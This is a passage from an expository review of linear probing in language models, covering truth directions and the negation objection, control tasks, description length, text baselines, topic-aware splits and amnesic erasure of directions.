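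Likelihood does not explain the results either. On the Spanish statements, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, and probes trained on likely text did well there. On the negated statements the correlation is negative, −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words, because a true statement such as that Paris is not in Australia is an odd thing to write. Probes trained on likely text scored below chance on datasets like these. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief, since everyone who knows the facts believes the true statements in their main datasets.

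### Changing the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They gave the model two labelled examples, a new statement about a Spanish word, and then the words "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the model's activations at a few positions and layers while it processed a false statement, and subtracted it for a true one. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

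Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE in the model's answer, averaged over statements. For the change from false to true, the effect is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it normally is in true ones. If D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, an effect of 0.85 raises D for the false ones to 0.56.

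| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

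The direction from the city statements nearly reversed the model's judgement of Spanish translations. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a good test score would be. The number comparisons gave a probe that was 97% accurate on the same Spanish statements, but their direction had a weak effect in the 13B model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model's answers. The direction from likely text classifies truth poorly in general, yet it shifted the answers considerably. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the Spanish statements. If so, the experiment separates the two less cleanly than the transfer tests do.

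In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why a model trained only to predict text would separate true from false statements. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then recognising a falsehood helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true from false along a straight line, which improved its predictions. They also found supporting evidence in ordinary pretrained models. However, if this explanation is right, the model learns whichever property neighbouring statements share, which in real text could as easily be the reliability of the source or agreement with common opinion as truth.

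### The negation objection

Marks and Tegmark included negated statements because of an objection Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a few months earlier. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about five subjects and tested them on a sixth, with fairly high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes, small neural networks with three hidden layers, on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three of the model's last layers.

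| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and most of these probes did worse. A score of 37% means that the probe often gave a negated statement the same label as the original, as if "not" were absent. Adding the original versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other subject to the training data helped surprisingly little.

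Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and looks for a probe p that gives them opposite and confident scores. For each pair, the penalty is

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

A statement and its negation differ in grammatical form as well as in truth. A probe that gives 0.97 to every statement without "not" and 0.03 to every statement with it has a penalty of only 0.0009, even though its scores do not depend on truth. The trained probes came close to this in the last layer, where the average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was between 50% and 57% in all training runs. Burns and colleagues included a step meant to prevent the probe from using grammatical form, but it did not work on these data. In Marks and Tegmark's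 later tests on the larger LLaMA-2 models, the same method transferred about as well as probes trained with labels, so it does not always fail in this way.

The deeper part of the objection is that researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are easy to verify and widely believed. A probe could detect "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and verifiable" and still get a nearly perfect score. Adding negated statements to the data rules out the first of these. Ruling out the other two would require statements on which truth and common belief differ, but people tend to disagree about how to label those. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because a probe that detects common belief can match a mistaken label. For example, the statement that humans have five senses is labelled true in Azaria and Mitchell's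 data, though it is doubtful but widely believed.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure on negation. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, spanned by two directions. Along a general direction t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along a polarity direction t_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated. Leaving aside everything else about the sentence, the activation is roughly

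h = τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

It follows that a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P, up to scale. Among negated statements, the difference between true and false is along t_G − t_P. Multiplying the two gives

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

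A probe trained only on affirmative statements also works on negated ones if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction. If the two have the same length, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if the polarity direction is longer, it gets their labels backwards. Training on statements and their opposites helps because, with equal numbers of each, the polarity parts cancel and the probe finds only the general direction, t_G. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was right for 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex, realistic lies.

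The lengths change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B lies along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the polarity direction and 0.10 for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both were about 0.33. By layer 16 the general direction had the larger share, and the polarity direction's share then shrank. A probe trained on affirmative city statements behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10 its AUC on negated city statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers it began to work on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general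 property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen much the same pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities start out opposite, become perpendicular and finally align.

However, depth alone cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They used the last layers of a 60-layer model, where a probe should transfer to negated statements if that model resembles Llama 3.1. Their probes were nonlinear and their sentences were more varied, and either difference may have affected the result.

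### Whether the direction is the same for every task

Statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words are very easy to judge. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more steps to judge. They ran four instruction-tuned models, including the two that Valer and colleagues used, on nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements. Three sets contain arithmetic with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". The other six are about which cities are in which countries, and range from single facts to counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. This keeps the required knowledge the same while the number of steps increases.

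In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for single facts, negations and pairs of facts were almost perfect from early or middle layers onwards. For arithmetic and for counting over five cities, probes could read truth only from much later layers, and less accurately. Counting over two cities was easy, probably because the model can check both. The probe's score dropped sharply with three cities and changed little more with four or five.

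The harder tasks also seem to use different directions. A probe trained on statements about five cities had an AUC of 0.82 on new statements of the same kind, while a probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on them. The information needed for the harder task was therefore present, but the probe trained on the easier task did not pick it up. However, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement, so some of what it learned from arithmetic clearly also applies to geography.

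There are two reasons to interpret the failures cautiously. First, as Poulis and colleagues point out, harder statements are also longer. Second, they did not compare the probes with the models' answers. A model of this size may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence, in which case there would be no judgement for the probe to detect.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion about a related question. They trained linear classifiers on a model's activations as it answered questions, to predict whether its answers were correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little similarity and did not transfer. When a penalty forced each classifier to use only a few entries of the activation, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different entries. Combining classifiers from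 several tasks did not solve the problem, probably because the activations for each task form a separate cluster. The failure to transfer is the most telling of these findings. The lack of shared entries is weaker evidence, because neighbouring entries often carry similar information and a penalty of this kind can select one or another almost by accident.

This contradicts Marks and Tegmark less directly than the title suggests. They studied whether a statement in the input is true and explicitly excluded question answering. Whether the model's own answer is correct also depends on other things, such as the question's difficulty and the model's certainty, and these may look different in mathematics and in trivia. Still, a probe trained on city statements will probably have trouble catching errors in a chatbot's answers.

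### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these probes have to call every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think this is a mistake because the labels reflect what people know, and nobody can be sure what a model has retained from its training. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if the model has never learned where Bissau is, labelling the statement false trains the probe to find a judgement the model has not made.

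They label a statement by how much support it has in the model's knowledge. A statement is labelled true if the model gives it a probability at or above a threshold greater than 0.5, false if its negation reaches that threshold, and "neither" otherwise. A statement that is not labelled true is therefore not necessarily labelled false, so a single direction with truth at one end and falsehood at the other may not be enough.

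The sAwMIL probe differs from the usual linear probe in two more ways. It uses the activations of all tokens in the statement and learns which carry the most information, whereas most researchers use only the last token. It can also leave a statement unlabelled if the score is too low. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled examples to set the minimum score at which the probe's labels are right at a chosen rate.

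Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models and three new datasets of statements labelled true, false or neither. The signal for "neither" was distinct from those for true and false, which were not always opposites of each other. The signals were often strongest in the third quarter of a model's layers. Linear probes worked better on chat models than on the base versions, which have only learned to predict text. However, a linear probe may not be enough for some models trained with human feedback or on the outputs of another model.

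For the simple true-or-false task, the practical lesson is that a probe's errors on obscure statements may belong to the labels. (How to relabel such statements is a question of label noise.)

### What changes when the model is asked to judge

Unlike chat training, which changes the model permanently, an instruction changes only what the model computes for one input. Poulis and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with and without an instruction directly, feeding it each statement once on its own and once with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe for each version and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

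For single facts, negations and pairs of facts, the truth direction found when the model only read a statement was almost at right angles to the one found when it was about to judge the statement. Different instructions to judge, such as asking whether the statement is "TRUE or FALSE", led to very similar directions. The model apparently encodes truth differently in the two cases, so a probe trained on plain statements can fail when the same statements come with a question. For simple facts and negations, the probe's performance fell sharply in certain layers, and for counting it was much lower throughout.

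The instruction also made the direction more general. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC of the one-step arithmetic probe on simple city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-step probe, which had transferred poorly without instructions, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mostly in probes trained on counting. The instruction did not improve transfer to the harder tasks, where true and false statements remained mixed together.

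Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference, so the last character is not responsible.
- Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or with the nonsense "Green table running bright." also turned the direction, but less, and transfer did not improve.
- Keeping the question but leaving out the word "Answer" produced nearly the same direction as the plain statement.

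Most surprisingly, putting the question before the statement had little effect on its own. The direction seems to turn when the model is about to answer, and the question seems to determine how far. This matters for comparisons such as the one by Valer and colleagues, which probes sentences without a question but takes the model's answers from a run with one.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked how a probe's performance changes within a single prompt. Their main experiments cover five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answers a question from a standard test, then sees its answer again and has to say whether it is correct. A difference-of-means probe on the last layer had an AUC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer. A newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.812 after the question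 "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.818 just before the model's reply. These figures are averages over fourteen combinations of model and dataset, from four of the five models, and AUC increased in every one.

The question makes correctness easier for a probe to read. But when Jang and colleagues took a probe trained before the question and applied it after the question, its AUC fell to 0.703. The information increased but also moved to a different direction, which fits what Poulis and colleagues found with plain statements.

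#### Separating the judgement from the reply

An activation taken just before the reply also contains information about the reply. A model that classifies an answer as correct should respond "Yes" to "Is the proposed answer correct?" but "No" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?". Jang and colleagues trained a probe with the first question, and its AUC dropped from 0.815 to 0.650 when they applied it to the second.

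Their remedy is to find the directions that depend on the form of the reply and remove them from the probe:

1. Give the model the same question and proposed answer under two different instructions, for example "Answer Yes or No" and "Answer A for correct or B for incorrect".
2. Subtract one activation from the other. The content is the same, so the difference comes from the instruction.
3. Repeat this for many inputs and find the few directions along which the differences vary most. The median number was eight. Call the matrix of these directions E.
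4. Replace the probe's weights w by (I − EEᵀ)w, which removes the part of w that lies along them.

Finding E doesn't require correct labels, which is why the title includes "label-free". The probe still needs labelled examples, but only under the ordinary question. The next table shows the AUC for four instructions that Jang and colleagues left out when they estimated E for this task. The last row shows the AUC for a probe trained directly on each instruction.

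| Source of the judgement | Negated question | "No" for correct | "False" for correct | "0" for correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.769 |
| Original probe | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| Probe after removal | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Probe trained on this instruction | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.810 |

The effect was even larger for two other kinds of judgement. With a negated question, the AUC for judging whether one statement follows from another rose from 0.504 to 0.827, and for judging whether a response is safe, it rose from 0.480 to 0.891. Removing the same number of random directions did not help. A comparison method that uses correct labels under two reply formats scored about as well, so the advantage is in needing fewer labels.

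The negation here is in the question, not the statement, so this result does not directly answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. It does show that a probe can still read a better judgement inside a model that answers unreliably. When the model's answers to the two forms of the question contradicted each other, a probe trained on its replies to the ordinary form and adjusted in this way still matched those replies, with an AUC of 0.953.

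The interference appears in the later layers. Halfway through the model, the unadjusted probe had an AUC of 0.786 with the ordinary question, 0.783 with the negated one and 0.781 when "No" meant correct. At nine tenths of the depth, the AUCs were 0.813, 0.632 and 0.648. A researcher who wants to read the model's judgement regardless of how the model has to express it can therefore use a middle layer and lose little accuracy.

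## From a probe's score to a claim about what the model represents

Suppose a linear probe correctly labels the tense of 95% of new sentences. The conclusion that the model represents tense and uses it depends on four premises. The score supports only the premise in the top row of the table, and the other three need separate experiments.

| Premise | What a researcher can still conclude if it is false |
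|---|---|
| The probe predicts the label on new sentences. | The probe has fitted its training sentences. The information may still be there in a form this probe cannot use. |
| The model, not the probe, did the work. | The activations preserve enough of the sentence for a classifier to learn the task from labelled examples. |
| The probe reads this property and not a confound. | The activations contain something that varies with the label in this dataset. |
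| The model uses the information. | The activations contain the property, possibly as a by-product with no effect on the output. |

The weaker conclusions are enough for some purposes. A probe used to sort sentences by tense needs only a good score on sentences like the ones it will sort. A probe meant to catch false statements on unfamiliar subjects must also not depend on a confound. A researcher who wants to explain the model's answers needs all four premises to hold.

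### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels words by part of speech, recognises the word "walk" and has learned from its training data that "walk" is a verb. Such a probe can label "walk" without any information from the model about the word's role in the sentence.

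Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example has 45 labels for parts of speech, and the control task works as follows:

1. Draw a random label for every distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping the labels about as frequent as in the real task.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random label, whatever the context.
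3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels are unrelated to language, so the model cannot have learned them from text. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activation and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table gives their results as percentages.

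| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity helped it almost entirely with memorising. Cutting it to ten units reduced accuracy very little. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so choosing a simple probe does not rule out memorisation as the reason for a high score.

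Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy even if that layer didn't represent grammar any better.

This control has to be adapted for sentence labels, because it relies on words recurring and most sentences in a dataset occur only once. If a researcher gives each sentence a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new sentences, however much it can memorise. The control score will be at chance, so the selectivity will look high. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across sentences, such as the main verb or the last word.

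*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

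Shuffling the labels within each language in Valer and colleagues' subjectivity data would show how well a probe can do from a sentence's language alone.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation genuinely encodes a property, though the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. A probe that only detects the word "will" could label most future sentences correctly and still do badly when every verb has a random label. Its selectivity would then be high even though it relied on a surface cue.

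Low selectivity is not conclusive either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a trained prompt, which reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points lower than on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, the prompt was the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines its random label, even though the model never learned that label.

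### Description length

Accuracy does not show how hard the task was for the probe to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating probing as a problem of sending a message.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. With three equally likely tenses and no probe, each label takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. But Bob does not have the trained probe at the start, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

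One solution, the variational code, is to send the probe's weights, using less precision for weights whose exact value matters little. The other, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends a small block of labels without a probe, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

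L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 8,000 tense sentences are split into blocks of 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The first block always takes 1,585 bits. If tense is easy to read from the activations, the later blocks might take 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 bits per sentence, bringing the total to 3,185 bits. If the probe needs thousands of examples to learn the pattern, they might take 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2 bits per sentence, bringing the total to 5,185. (These figures are invented.) In both cases the last block takes 0.2 bits per sentence, so the two probes' final accuracy could well be the same.

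Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the online code was longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the first layer above the word vectors, it was 515 kilobits for the random labels and 96 for the real ones. The variational code gave similar results and pruned the probe, leaving 272 and 260 units in the two hidden layers for the random labels and 55 and 35 for the real ones.

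Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random starting point sometimes changed how ELMo's two upper layers ranked by accuracy, but never how they ranked by description length. But like selectivity, description length cannot show which property a probe detects. A tense probe that relies on the word "will" would have a short code because the word is easy to detect.

### The argument for stronger probes

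In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the preference for weak probes. They argue that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations contain about a label should use the best probe they can find.

Let T be the label and R the activation. The information that R contains about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

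where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For Valer and colleagues' tense sentences, H(T) is about 1.58 bits. No probe can have an expected penalty on new sentences below H(T | R), so subtracting the penalty from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. A penalty of 0.2 bits means that the activations contain at least 1.38 bits about tense. If a stronger probe reduces the penalty to 0.1, the bound rises to 1.48, which is closer to the true value.

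On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations contain the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe cannot learn the task unless the activations contain the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a table that stores each word's label, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also memorise much of what they know about a language.

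The argument is sound for the quantity it defines, but, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, the activations can contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself. As with Alain and Bengio's images, processing a sentence cannot add information about its label, and none is lost if every sentence produces a different activation.

The words "Paris is in France" determine whether the statement is true, so an untrained model that gives every statement a distinct activation would contain complete information about the truth of all of them. It would be absurd to say that this model represents truth. Training can only make the information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one attempt to measure it, and is a better guide to what a model has worked out than the total amount of information.

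Pimentel and colleagues also compare activations with fixed word vectors, which ignore context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on the fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. Part of speech is therefore a poor test of whether a model takes context into account, because the word alone is almost enough to predict the answer.

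### Baselines without the trained model

The same problem arises with sentence labels, and the simplest check is to train a classifier on the text itself, using the same split as for the probe. On the two-tense task of Conneau and colleagues, single words gave a fairly good score, and adding pairs of neighbouring words brought little or no improvement. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, similarly found that processing word order made almost no difference to tense scores for neural networks they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network that added up its word vectors gave a score of 82.4%, while three networks that read the words in order gave 80.4% to 82.9%.

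Character sequences for language and a keyword search for tense would be suitable baselines for Valer and colleagues' data, and both would probably score high. If a baseline matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has done anything beyond preserving the words. It does not prove that the probe relies on them, however, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Sentences in which the cue and the label disagree are more informative:

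- "The train will have left by now" contains "will" but is a guess about something that has already happened.
- Hindi written in Latin letters separates the language from its usual script.
- Dutch product reviews would separate language from text type, if the Dutch training sentences are all captions.

A probe that fails on such sentences was probably using the cue. If it succeeds, the cue cannot be the whole explanation.

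Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture. Alajrami and Aletras compare a trained and an untrained BERT using figures from earlier work, and add models they trained themselves. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer.

| Model | Sentence length | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| BERT, untrained | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Full size, trained to predict random classes | 95.0% | 72.1% |
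| Medium size, trained to predict hidden words | 92.3% | 85.9% |
| Medium size, trained to predict random classes | 92.9% | 86.1% |

Most of the score for sentence length does not come from training. For tense, training adds 26 points, so the trained model clearly contributes, but it is less clear what the model must be trained to do. The medium-sized model in the last row was trained to assign each hidden word to one of five random classes, and tense was as readable from its activations as from those of a model with ordinary training. Alajrami and Aletras suspect that the training text and the size of the model matter more than the training objective. However, their probes had hidden layers and 100,000 training sentences, so the probes may have learned more of the task themselves than a linear probe with 8,000 sentences would.

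An untrained baseline can also keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them, which is a stricter test of what those layers contribute. But comparing accuracy alone may understate what a trained layer adds. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on such a model and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, while selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one. The probe on the random layers therefore probably relied more on recognising words.

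### Testing on unfamiliar topics

A baseline can only test for cues that the researcher has thought of. Splitting the data so that related sentences stay together is a more general precaution. Conneau and colleagues did this with verb forms and Antici and colleagues with news articles. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, use the split to measure how much a probe's success depends on the topic:

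1. Sort the sentences into topics by which words tend to occur together.
2. Train a probe on four fifths of the sentences in one topic.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth, and separately on sentences from each of the other topics.
4. Repeat this for every topic and for different numbers of topics, from 5 to 50, and average the results.

They expected no effect on detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, because swapping words does not change the topic. They expected a large effect on deciding whether an expression such as "blow a trumpet" is an idiom or literal. The baseline was GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The table gives the AUC.

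| Task | Input to the probe | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | GloVe | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| Swapped words | Best BERT layer | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| Idioms | GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 |
| Idioms | Best BERT layer | 0.861 | 0.771 |

The results match both expectations. Topic helps with idioms, but BERT still does much better than guessing on other topics, so topic is only part of the explanation. Replacing the activations with random vectors gave an AUC of about 0.50 on both tasks, which confirms that the probe could not succeed on new sentences without some information in its input.

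The gap for idioms may overstate the role of topic. The dataset has only 2,566 sentences with 53 expressions, and the same expression can appear in both the training and test data. Expressions also cluster by topic, so test sentences on a topic seen in training probably contain more of the expressions seen in training.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher ran the same test on eight standard tasks, including past against present tense, and probes did better on familiar topics in all of them. A sentence's topic does not usually determine its tense, but a familiar topic probably brings familiar verbs. These would help a tense probe tested on a random split, but the effect would not be visible in its score. The test would be even more useful for subjectivity, where topic is a likely cue.

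### Information the model does not need

A probe may detect the right property even if the model never uses it. Ravichander and colleagues deliberately created this situation using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

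Across four network designs, tense probes scored 78% to 83% on networks that did not need tense for their task, and 80% to 83% on networks that did. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which already contained information about tense from earlier training on ordinary text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the scores dropped to between 61% and 64%, which was still above the 50% expected from guessing and about the same for both groups.

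A more controlled, artificial task gave the same result. The networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected the c well above chance. It did less well on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant details.

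This does not transfer directly to language models, because they learn to predict text, and nearly everything about a sentence, including its tense, helps with that at some point. But the problem is the same for any particular output. A model can encode the tense of "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" and not use it when asked whether the statement is true.

### Erasing a direction

A more direct test is to change the activation and watch the output. To erase a direction w, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

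h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

A researcher can set the activation's component along a two-label probe's weights w to the same value for every sentence, so that the probe gives them all the same score. The researcher can also add a multiple of w to the activation, as Marks and Tegmark did to change a model's judgement of Spanish translations. If the model relies on the direction of w, either change should affect its answers predictably.

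Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. Erasing one direction is usually not enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a linear probe, erased its directions, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did clearly better than the majority-class baseline. BERT's final layer then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

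| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct, unaltered | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone refutes the idea that information a probe can read at a layer must be in use there.

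BERT's accuracy was high in this experiment because its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, erasing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random erasure reduced it to 54.6%.

### Objections to causal tests

Erasing many directions can damage information unrelated to the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the experiment and compares the original method with two alternatives that remove only one direction per class. In mean projection, that direction is the difference between a class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

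| Property | Method | Directions removed | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Repeated probes | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | Repeated probes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
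| Part of speech, 45 classes | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 765 directions leaves almost nothing. Random erasure then did more harm than erasing part of speech. The original method therefore could not show that BERT uses the finer classes, but the gentler methods could. They support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but suggest a much smaller effect, with a loss of 4 to 7 points for the 12 classes rather than 32 points. With three tenses, mean projection would remove only two of 4,096 dimensions, so damage to other information should be a minor concern.

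Correlated properties are harder to deal with. Erasing a tense direction may also erase any trace of the word "will", and the output may change for that reason. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the model the correct label back and retraining its last step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label could explain the damage. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level. But retraining can also teach the model to compensate for other losses, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure may still have removed unrelated properties.

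A lack of change is also ambiguous. These methods remove only what a linear probe can read, so the model could still use the property in a nonlinear form. The model may also have finished using the property in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries.

Adding too much of a direction can produce activations that no real sentence would produce. If the answer changes, the direction can influence the model, but the model may not normally rely on it. Useful controls include adding random directions of the same length and adding different amounts of the direction, including some no larger than the normal difference in activations between the labels.

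### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

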